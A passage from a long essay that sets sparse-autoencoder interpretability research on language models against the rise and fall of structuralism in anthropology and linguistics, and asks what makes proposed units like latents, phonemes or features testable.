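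Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes but also checked whether an autoencoder was necessary. In a collection of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts more often ended with a space. They then ran an ordinary classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded mainly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw in the collection.

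In another case, a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences didn't match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models also differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority vote considerably more often than a classifier trained on the faulty labels did. An ordinary classifier could also find many of the errors, but the latent had an advantage here because its training never used the labels.

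The reply in *Position* fairly describes what the negative results covered, but it still needs its own test, because a method's defenders can always point to tasks that nobody has tried. Researchers could hide several unusual patterns in a dataset and see whether teams with an autoencoder find more of them than teams with ordinary classifiers. If the autoencoder teams did no better, that would cast doubt on the claim about discovery.

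Even success would not show that latents are natural units. As Leach could have said of structuralism, a false theory can suggest a good place to look, and whoever finds something there can check it without the theory.

### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who had also worked on *Position*, make a much bolder claim in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They propose that a model builds its representation of every text from one fixed list of directions, which they call atoms, using only a few at a time. They then work out what autoencoders should find if this is true.

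They first proved that almost no other dictionary can do as well as such a list. Suppose the list has M atoms, no text needs more than K of them, and the texts combine them in enough different ways. Then no other dictionary can represent every text exactly using fewer than K directions for each, and any dictionary with fewer than M directions in total must use at least 2K for some texts.

Their example shows why. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree" to save a word. But to describe a tree alone, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", which cancels the saving. The proof assumes that atoms exist, and Peng and colleagues admit that its conclusion is strong enough to make some people doubt that assumption.

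Real dictionaries are probably too small to include every atom, so the researchers proved a second result about small ones. If a dictionary has room for m directions, uses the right sparsity and comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction, it will contain every atom for which

p ≥ C × T(m)

Here p is the share of texts that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of the shares of all atoms rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Common atoms should therefore appear first, and larger dictionaries should keep them while adding rarer ones.

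Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents and, like Paulo and Belrose, counted two directions as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7.

| Prediction | What would count against it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Many directions in a small dictionary appear in every larger one | They keep disappearing as dictionaries grow | For dictionaries of 4,096, 73% matched in all five larger sizes for one model and 69% for the other |
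| Dictionaries trained on different texts share many directions | They overlap no more than those from a simpler method | They shared 26% to 59%, while principal component analysis mostly shared none and never more than 15% |
| Large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow features | Broad features never return after splitting | On letters, places and species, the two largest sizes did best at every level |

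These are good tests because many researchers would have expected different results. If larger dictionaries only cut the same material into finer pieces, few directions should have lasted. The researchers found this pattern with k-means clustering, an older method that sorts data into groups. The groups kept shrinking as the researchers asked for more.

However, the theorem is less exact than the results make it look. Suppose the second most common atom is a quarter as common as the first, the third is a ninth as common, and so on. If C is 1, the theorem guarantees only that a dictionary of 4,096 will contain the 64 most common atoms, which is less than 2% of its size. The theorem therefore did not predict 70%, and a result of 5% would have counted against the theory without contradicting the theorem.

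One result also complicates the evidence for the third prediction. A latent in a small dictionary responded to nearly everything that began with "a". In a larger dictionary, the closest latent missed most inputs beginning with "ab" because another latent responded to them instead. In the largest dictionary, the broad latent appeared again.

| Latents in the dictionary | Latents active at a time | Inputs beginning with "ab" that activated the "a" latent |
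|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% |

The dip and recovery are not much evidence for a law about size, even though the theory implied that lost features should return. The largest dictionary was also allowed four times as many active latents, and when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries just as many, the dip disappeared. Strict sparsity, rather than size, probably caused most of the loss. This does not refute the prediction about large dictionaries.

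The theory is also hard to refute because it depends on the right sparsity, and nobody knows K for a real model. If a broad feature stayed lost, someone could always say that the sparsity was wrong. The researchers have so far tested only embedding models, leaving the activations inside language models for later. When Paulo and Belrose trained two large dictionaries on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, only 30% of latents appeared in both. They made a different comparison, so their finding doesn't contradict the 70%, but it is a reason not to assume that the earlier result will hold for language models.

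### Repairs and rescues

Scientists rarely abandon a theory after one failed prediction, and they are often right not to. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet should be. Observers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without one.

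Both proposals were repairs, because each specified where astronomers should look and could turn out to be wrong. If Le Verrier had said that the planet near Mercury existed but could not be detected, he would only have rescued the theory. The philosopher Imre Lakatos based an account of scientific progress on this distinction. Calling an unexpected jaguar an inversion is a rescue unless the analyst can also say which other myths should have inverted jaguars.

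The most common response to a missing feature is that a larger dictionary would find it. Unless that response includes a size at which the feature should appear, no result can refute it, because a larger dictionary can always be trained. Peng and colleagues make it testable by predicting that common features will appear before rare ones. If rare features reliably appeared before common ones of the same kind, their theory would be wrong.

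On the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used, some designs missed more than 90% of the known features even with the right number of latents, so dictionary size cannot explain every missing feature. This doesn't refute Peng and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to dictionaries close to the best possible, and these were not. But it shows that training can fall far short of what the theorem requires, even when the atoms certainly exist.

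Peng and colleagues also need to explain the directions in small dictionaries that don't reappear in larger ones. They call these molecules, meaning mixtures of atoms that a larger dictionary should separate. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and the largest dictionary had separate latents for several of these subjects. But this explanation could easily protect their account from any counterevidence if every direction that lasts is counted as an atom and every other one as a molecule.

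But it also predicts that molecules that share an atom should point in similar directions, and that the similarity should fade as they separate. For 22 latents that responded to initial letters beginning with "a", the median similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 33,000 to 0.008 in the largest. Here too, the larger dictionary allowed more active latents, so the result doesn't show that size caused the drop.

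Peng and colleagues apply the same idea to Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had found latents for other San Francisco landmarks, such as Alcatraz, near the model's Golden Gate Bridge latent. Peng and colleagues think that these latents are molecules sharing an atom for the area, and that Anthropic's sparsity penalty was too high. Anthropic could check this by retraining the dictionary with a lower penalty. If the landmark latents stayed just as close together, the explanation would have failed on a model that wasn't used to develop it.

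New autoencoder designs are harder to judge, because most improve some score. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer ones did slightly better at classification, but the difference could have been due to chance. Smith and colleagues recommend starting from a known fault, proposing a cause, changing the design to remove that cause, and checking that the fault has shrunk. They mention Matryoshka autoencoders, which organise their latents at several scales, as a promising case because this design greatly reduced absorption.

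Claflin's design starts from the errors that Gurnee's test revealed. He suggests that autoencoders leave out how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". He added a component that uses combinations of latents to predict what the ordinary reconstruction misses. Training this component together with the autoencoder reduced the reconstruction error by 41% and roughly halved the excess change in the model's predictions.

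Those figures alone don't support his explanation, because almost any extra component will reduce the error. Most of the improvement came from a part of the component that only adds latents up, which cannot represent a combination like the one in his example. But he also tested a new prediction. If his explanation is right, changing one of the added units should affect formal and emotional words in a way that the two properties don't produce separately. He found such an effect, with about a 3% probability of arising by chance, and no similar effect for a comparison unit. He had picked the unit from 7,500 candidates for its sensitivity to formality and emotion, so the result needs repeating with new words and another model.

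## Why structuralism lost its standing and what outlived it

A theory can lose its followers without any new evidence against it, so the decline of structuralism is a much stronger warning to AI researchers if evidence contributed to it. In *At long last*, the anthropologist David Graeber (2017) doubted that it did. He described scholars throwing out the whole project and replacing it with post-structuralism, which he thought was mostly the same thing. Graeber had studied under one of Lévi-Strauss's rivals and admitted that his account was harsh. It also leaves out the critics who checked particular claims, such as those who searched the Tsimshian sources. But he was right that many of the pressures on structuralism had little to do with whether its units were real.

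### Derrida's lecture

In 1966 Johns Hopkins University held a conference to introduce French structuralism to American scholars. In his lecture there, *Structure, Sign and Play in the Discourse of the Human Sciences*, the philosopher Jacques Derrida questioned the idea of structure itself. He argued that people who describe a structure nearly always give it a centre, such as God, human nature or consciousness, that holds the rest in place. The centre is supposed to organise a system of signs while standing outside it, and Derrida thought nothing with a meaning could do that. A dictionary is a rough analogy. It defines every word using other words, so no entry can support all the others without needing a definition itself.

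This argument applies equally to every structure, so no myth or poem could count as evidence for or against it. It is also compatible with natural units, because a system can have definite parts without a centre. English has no central phoneme, but its speakers still distinguish "pin" from "bin".

Derrida's remarks on Lévi-Strauss were more specific. In his first book on kinship, Lévi-Strauss had classed whatever is universal and spontaneous as natural, and whatever depends on a society's rules as cultural. He considered the ban on incest a rule that all societies have, so it fit both descriptions. He called this a scandal but kept using the distinction. In 1962 he wrote that the distinction now seemed "of primarily methodological importance". In Householder's terms, his view of one of his most important distinctions had changed from God's truth to hocus-pocus.

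Derrida also quoted a passage from *The Raw and the Cooked* in which Lévi-Strauss conceded that "themes can be split up ad infinitum" and that a myth's unity results from the attempt to interpret it. Lévi-Strauss called the book itself a kind of myth. Derrida asked whether all accounts of myths were then equally good, and he didn't think Lévi-Strauss had an answer.

On evidence, though, Derrida was kinder than many critics. He granted that Lévi-Strauss always offered his structures as hypotheses that new information could overturn. Lévi-Strauss compared himself to a linguist who works out a grammar from a few sentences and corrects it after seeing more. The comparison is less reassuring because listeners can't reject a wrongly analysed myth as reliably as speakers reject an ungrammatical sentence.

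Morrissey, in *Derrida, Algeria, and “Structure, Sign, and Play”*, calls the lecture's reception in America spectacularly successful and remarkably simplified. He also quotes a report that deconstruction, the style of reading Derrida inspired, is now dead in literature departments. Deconstruction's rise and fall is weak evidence about whether myths have units.

### Chomsky's counterexamples

Chomsky's attack on structural linguistics came earlier and relied much more on evidence. Many American structuralists wanted a procedure that would lead from recorded speech to a list of units. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky argued that this was too much to ask of a theory, and that a theory should help linguists choose the better of two grammars, however they had arrived at them. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) presents the wider disagreement as one between describing language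 as people use it and specifying abstract rules.

Chomsky supported his case with sentences that any English speaker could judge. "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please" seem to divide into the same kinds of units in the same order. But in the first, other people please John, while in the second, John pleases them. A list of the units and their order doesn't explain this difference.

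In 1959 his colleague Morris Halle raised a related problem for the phoneme. Russian consonants become voiced before certain other voiced consonants. When *t* becomes *d*, one phoneme replaces another. When *ch* becomes voiced, the resulting sound never distinguishes one Russian word from another, so structuralists treated that sound as a variant of the same phoneme. They had to describe a single process twice. Halle rejected the structuralists' separate level of phonemes but kept distinctive features, so he could describe the process once.

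These arguments were damaging because they concerned facts about particular languages. They didn't show that myths or poems lack natural units, but Lévi-Strauss had drawn much of his confidence from the success of structural linguistics, which many linguists were abandoning by the 1960s.

### Missing people and missing history

In *The Cerebral Savage* (1967), the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz complained that Lévi-Strauss's structuralist method did away with history and replaced particular people with a single Savage Mind. He also held that an anthropologist's idea of a savage is the key to understanding that anthropologist's work.

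Marxists had a similar complaint, since they held that people change society by acting on it. Lévi-Strauss's best-known opponent was Jean-Paul Sartre, who was trying to reconcile Marxism with individual freedom. Lévi-Strauss replied to him in the last chapter of *The Savage Mind* (1962). According to Clarke, later structuralists also objected that Lévi-Strauss had treated the unconscious mind as fixed, so it could produce only static structures. The Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser tried to solve this problem by adding practices through which structures could change.

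Leaving out history isn't always a mistake. A linguist can list the phonemes of English today without knowing how they developed. Lévi-Strauss knew that societies change, and *Anti historicism and the Algerian War* notes his evidence that groups revised their totemic practices as their populations changed. The objection is stronger where he used theory to settle a historical question. He wrote, for example, that language must have arisen "in one fell swoop", arguing that things could not have begun to have meaning gradually. More generally, a series of historical accidents may explain a widespread pattern just as well as the permanent workings of the mind, and choosing between the two explanations requires historical evidence.

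In May 1968, protests by French students and workers made the dispute political. Someone wrote on a blackboard at the Sorbonne that structures don't take to the streets. The anthropologist Albert Doja mentions in *Claude Lévi-Strauss (1908-2009)* (2010) that Lévi-Strauss had reservations about the protests. The protests made structuralism look out of touch, but they were not evidence against Lévi-Strauss's analysis of any kinship system.

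### Fashion and the defenders' reply

By then structuralism had become a fashion. Clarke associates it more with famous names and slogans, such as "the death of the subject", than with a clear doctrine. He says its followers had the "missionary zeal" of the previous generation's existentialists, and that many of them were the same people. Supporters who had taken up structuralism so easily could easily abandon it too.

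Graeber blamed the French academic system, which he said usually put one man at the top of each discipline. Lévi-Strauss held that position in anthropology, and Graeber thought the lack of challenge let a brilliant man spend decades on something like crossword puzzles. He also claimed that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu had to leave anthropology because it had no room for another theorist.

Doja (2006), in *The shoulders of our giants*, argues that the backlash was misdirected. He distinguishes Lévi-Strauss's work from the fashion for structuralism and says critics lost sight of the work's main contribution, a rigorous way of relating culture to the mind. On his account, the work on kinship owed more to Marcel Mauss's theory of gifts, in which exchange creates ties between people, than to linguistics. The work on myth owed at least as much to information theory, which treats a myth as a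 message and each version as an imperfect copy.

Imperfect copies can preserve a message. If each of five versions has an 80% chance of keeping a yes-or-no detail correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. But five unrelated stories would also produce a majority on every such detail, so a majority doesn't show that the versions share an original message, and critics doubted that they did.

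Doja also responds to the charge that Lévi-Strauss's hypotheses were self-validating, arguing that Lévi-Strauss relied on the relevance of his results and used his method as a flexible guide, not a mechanical recipe. Flexibility helps in finding ideas but makes them harder to test. In his 2010 article, Doja added that errors of detail don't undermine the major generalisations. That is a reasonable defence of a broad claim, such as that exchange helps hold societies together, but it doesn't work well for units of myth, because the details of the stories are the main evidence for them.

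Doja is right that the collapse of a fashion doesn't refute the work that inspired it. Critics showed that Lévi-Strauss had given too little reason to believe in the natural units he proposed for myths, but they never showed that myths have no such units.

### Six thousand groups of sounds

Distinctive features survived the decline of structuralism and became part of the theory that replaced it. Chomsky and Halle revised Jakobson's list in *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), and many linguists came to assume that children are born with a universal set of features. In *The Emergence of Distinctive Features* (2008), Mielke tested this assumption using descriptions of 628 language varieties.

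The case for features rests on groups of sounds that behave alike. In Turkish, "my book" is *kitabım* but "book" is *kitap*, because *b* becomes *p* at the end of a word. In the same position, *d* becomes *t* and *z* becomes *s*. A linguist who treats voicing as a feature can describe all three changes with one rule. But in Evenki, a language of Siberia, *v*, *s* and *g* become nasal after a nasal sound, while *d* doesn't. No combination of the usual features picks out *v*, *s* and *g* without including other sounds.

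Mielke collected 6,077 groups that take part in such changes and tried to describe each one using three well-known feature theories. He then repeated the test with every real group replaced by a random one of the same size from the same language, a kind of negative control that structuralists seldom ran. The table shows the share of groups that each theory could describe with a single combination of features, and the share it could describe when he also allowed up to three combinations, or one combination minus another.

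| Feature theory | Real groups, one combination | Random groups, one combination | Real groups, looser rule | Random groups, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobson and colleagues, 1952 | 60% | 6% | 88% | 50% |
| Chomsky and Halle, 1968 | 71% | 8% | 96% | 60% |
| Clements and Hume, 1995 | 64% | 5% | 89% | 49% |

Under the stricter rule, all three theories describe real groups far more often than random ones, so features capture something about how languages organise sounds. But about a quarter of the real groups fit none of the theories, which counts against a fixed universal set of features. The looser rule lets the theories describe most of these remaining groups, but also about half or more of the random ones. Lévi-Strauss's use of inversion had a similar drawback.

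Mielke argues instead that features emerge as languages change and people learn them. He compares the universal set of features to a restaurant chain that doesn't exist. Many North American cities have an Ethiopian restaurant called Blue Nile, though no single company owns them all. Different owners keep choosing the name because the river rises in Ethiopia and customers have heard of the Nile. Similarly, people everywhere have much the same mouths and ears, so unrelated languages can develop the same groups of sounds without an inborn set of features.

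The same caution applies to the latent for Arabic script that recurred in two language models, since both had learned from the same text.

For the survey, Mielke relied on grammars by hundreds of other linguists, some of whom may have had features in mind when they described the sounds. That bias would probably make the theories look better than they are, so it doesn't explain the groups that fit none of them.

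Mielke presents his theory as continuing Jakobson's work, not rejecting it. A feature can be a natural unit of one language without belonging to a universal list. The linguist B. Elan Dresher likewise rejects a universal ordering of features. *Contrastive Hierarchy Theory and the Nature of Features* (2021) calls a feature active only if the language's sound patterns require it, and sets out the hypothesis that every active feature also helps distinguish phonemes. A clear case of an active feature that distinguishes no phonemes would refute the hypothesis.

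### Kinship terms and word meanings

The study of kinship terms survived because researchers changed the question. Cognitive anthropologists had already turned from formal definitions to people's judgements of similarity. More recent researchers ask why languages have the sets of terms they do. *Looking forward* (Mansfield and Wilcox, 2024) describes studies that treat each set as a compromise between precision and simplicity. A separate word for every kind of relative would be precise but hard to learn, while a single word for all relatives would be simple but uninformative. Languages group relatives differently, but they tend to balance precision and simplicity efficiently. The prediction that they would do so could have failed, but its success still doesn't show which contrasts a speaker has in mind.

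Saussure's view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words has had a more surprising revival. In the 1950s Harris and Firth connected a word's meaning to the contexts it appears in. Computer scientists later counted these contexts to represent each word as a list of numbers, and language models took the approach much further. Vromen's *Language Models as Semiotic Machines* (2024) argues that these representations fit Saussure's account of meaning. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) adds that relations within a text are enough to infer meaning the vast majority of the time, though it doesn't offer this as a complete theory.

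According to *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), the numbers for a single word have no significance outside the model. For example, two words at the points (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. Rotating the whole space by a quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Every number changes, but the similarity is still 0.6, and the model would behave the same if its other parts were rotated to match.

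Not everyone accepts the structuralist reading. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) sides with Chomsky, arguing that models need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, while people learn from little input and build hierarchical structures of thought. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) also denies that the models let researchers study language "as is". *Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues more narrowly that patterns of use can reflect meaning without being all there is to it.

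The success of language models shows that relations between words carry much more information about meaning than many people expected, but it is weaker evidence that meaning has natural units. A complete table of distances between towns fixes their positions relative to one another, but doesn't show where one region ends and the next begins. Evidence for units has to be more specific. Mansfield and Wilcox cite one example, a study that found parts of a network that track whether a word is singular or plural, which is a distinction linguists had made long before anyone looked for it in a network.

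### What the survivors share

Most of what survived can be checked against something other than the analyst's own judgement. Speakers can reject a proposed contrast between phonemes. Distinctive features have to account for sounds that change together, and theories of kinship terms have to account for the systems that languages actually have. Models of word meaning can be tested on text that wasn't used to build them. The columns that analysts sorted a myth into and the symmetries they found in a sonnet had no equally good check.

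These are only a few cases, picked with hindsight, and the ideas may also have lasted because they were useful. Phonemes help people design alphabets, for example, and lists of numbers that represent words help search engines find related documents. An idea can also become popular without an outside check, as deconstruction did.

Graeber's teacher, Terence Turner, came closer than most to finding such a check for myths. He spent decades visiting the Kayapó of Brazil and heard the same stories from different narrators, so he knew which parts people found funny or frightening and which were one narrator's additions. He took the episode as the basic unit of a story and tried to explain how a myth shapes its listeners' feelings as well as their ideas. Listeners' reactions could be evidence against his reading, though weaker evidence than a speaker's judgement about "pin" and "bin".

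But few people had a chance to test Turner's approach. According to Graeber, the University of Chicago gave Turner tenure based on a book about one Kayapó myth, which he then withdrew from publication. The book appeared in 2017. For decades his students passed around photocopies of his unpublished essays, sometimes in several versions.

### Two research communities

Lévi-Strauss worked largely from published myths and descriptions of societies, so his critics could often obtain his evidence, but they couldn't rerun his analysis. Outsiders who want to check an analysis of the largest commercial language models know the method but can't get the activations.

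Many of the most damaging tests of autoencoders therefore used open models such as Pythia and Gemma, which let outsiders repeat the whole process. Some of this advantage over Lévi-Strauss's critics comes from the period rather than the researchers' character. Mansfield and Wilcox note that articles in major linguistics journals now often come with code and data, and Mielke put his database of sound patterns online.

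Sharing can also spread mistakes, as it did with the common random seed in Google DeepMind's collection and the two unreliable tests in *SAEBench*. But in both cases, openness helped other people find the problem.

Structuralists and interpretability researchers have also treated criticism differently. Leach complained that Lévi-Strauss rarely considered that he might be wrong. Some of the strongest evidence against autoencoders came from people who had hoped they would succeed, including the DeepMind team that published its disappointing results and changed its research direction. Researchers who build a method know where to look for its faults, and these researchers were willing to report them. But they still have careers in interpretability, so they may find it easier to give up one method than the idea that models have features to find.

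Power is concentrated in AI research, much as Graeber saw it concentrated in French anthropology. A few companies own the most capable models, employ many of the people who study them, and decide what outsiders may examine. For instance, only Anthropic can test Peng and colleagues' explanation of the San Francisco landmark latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.
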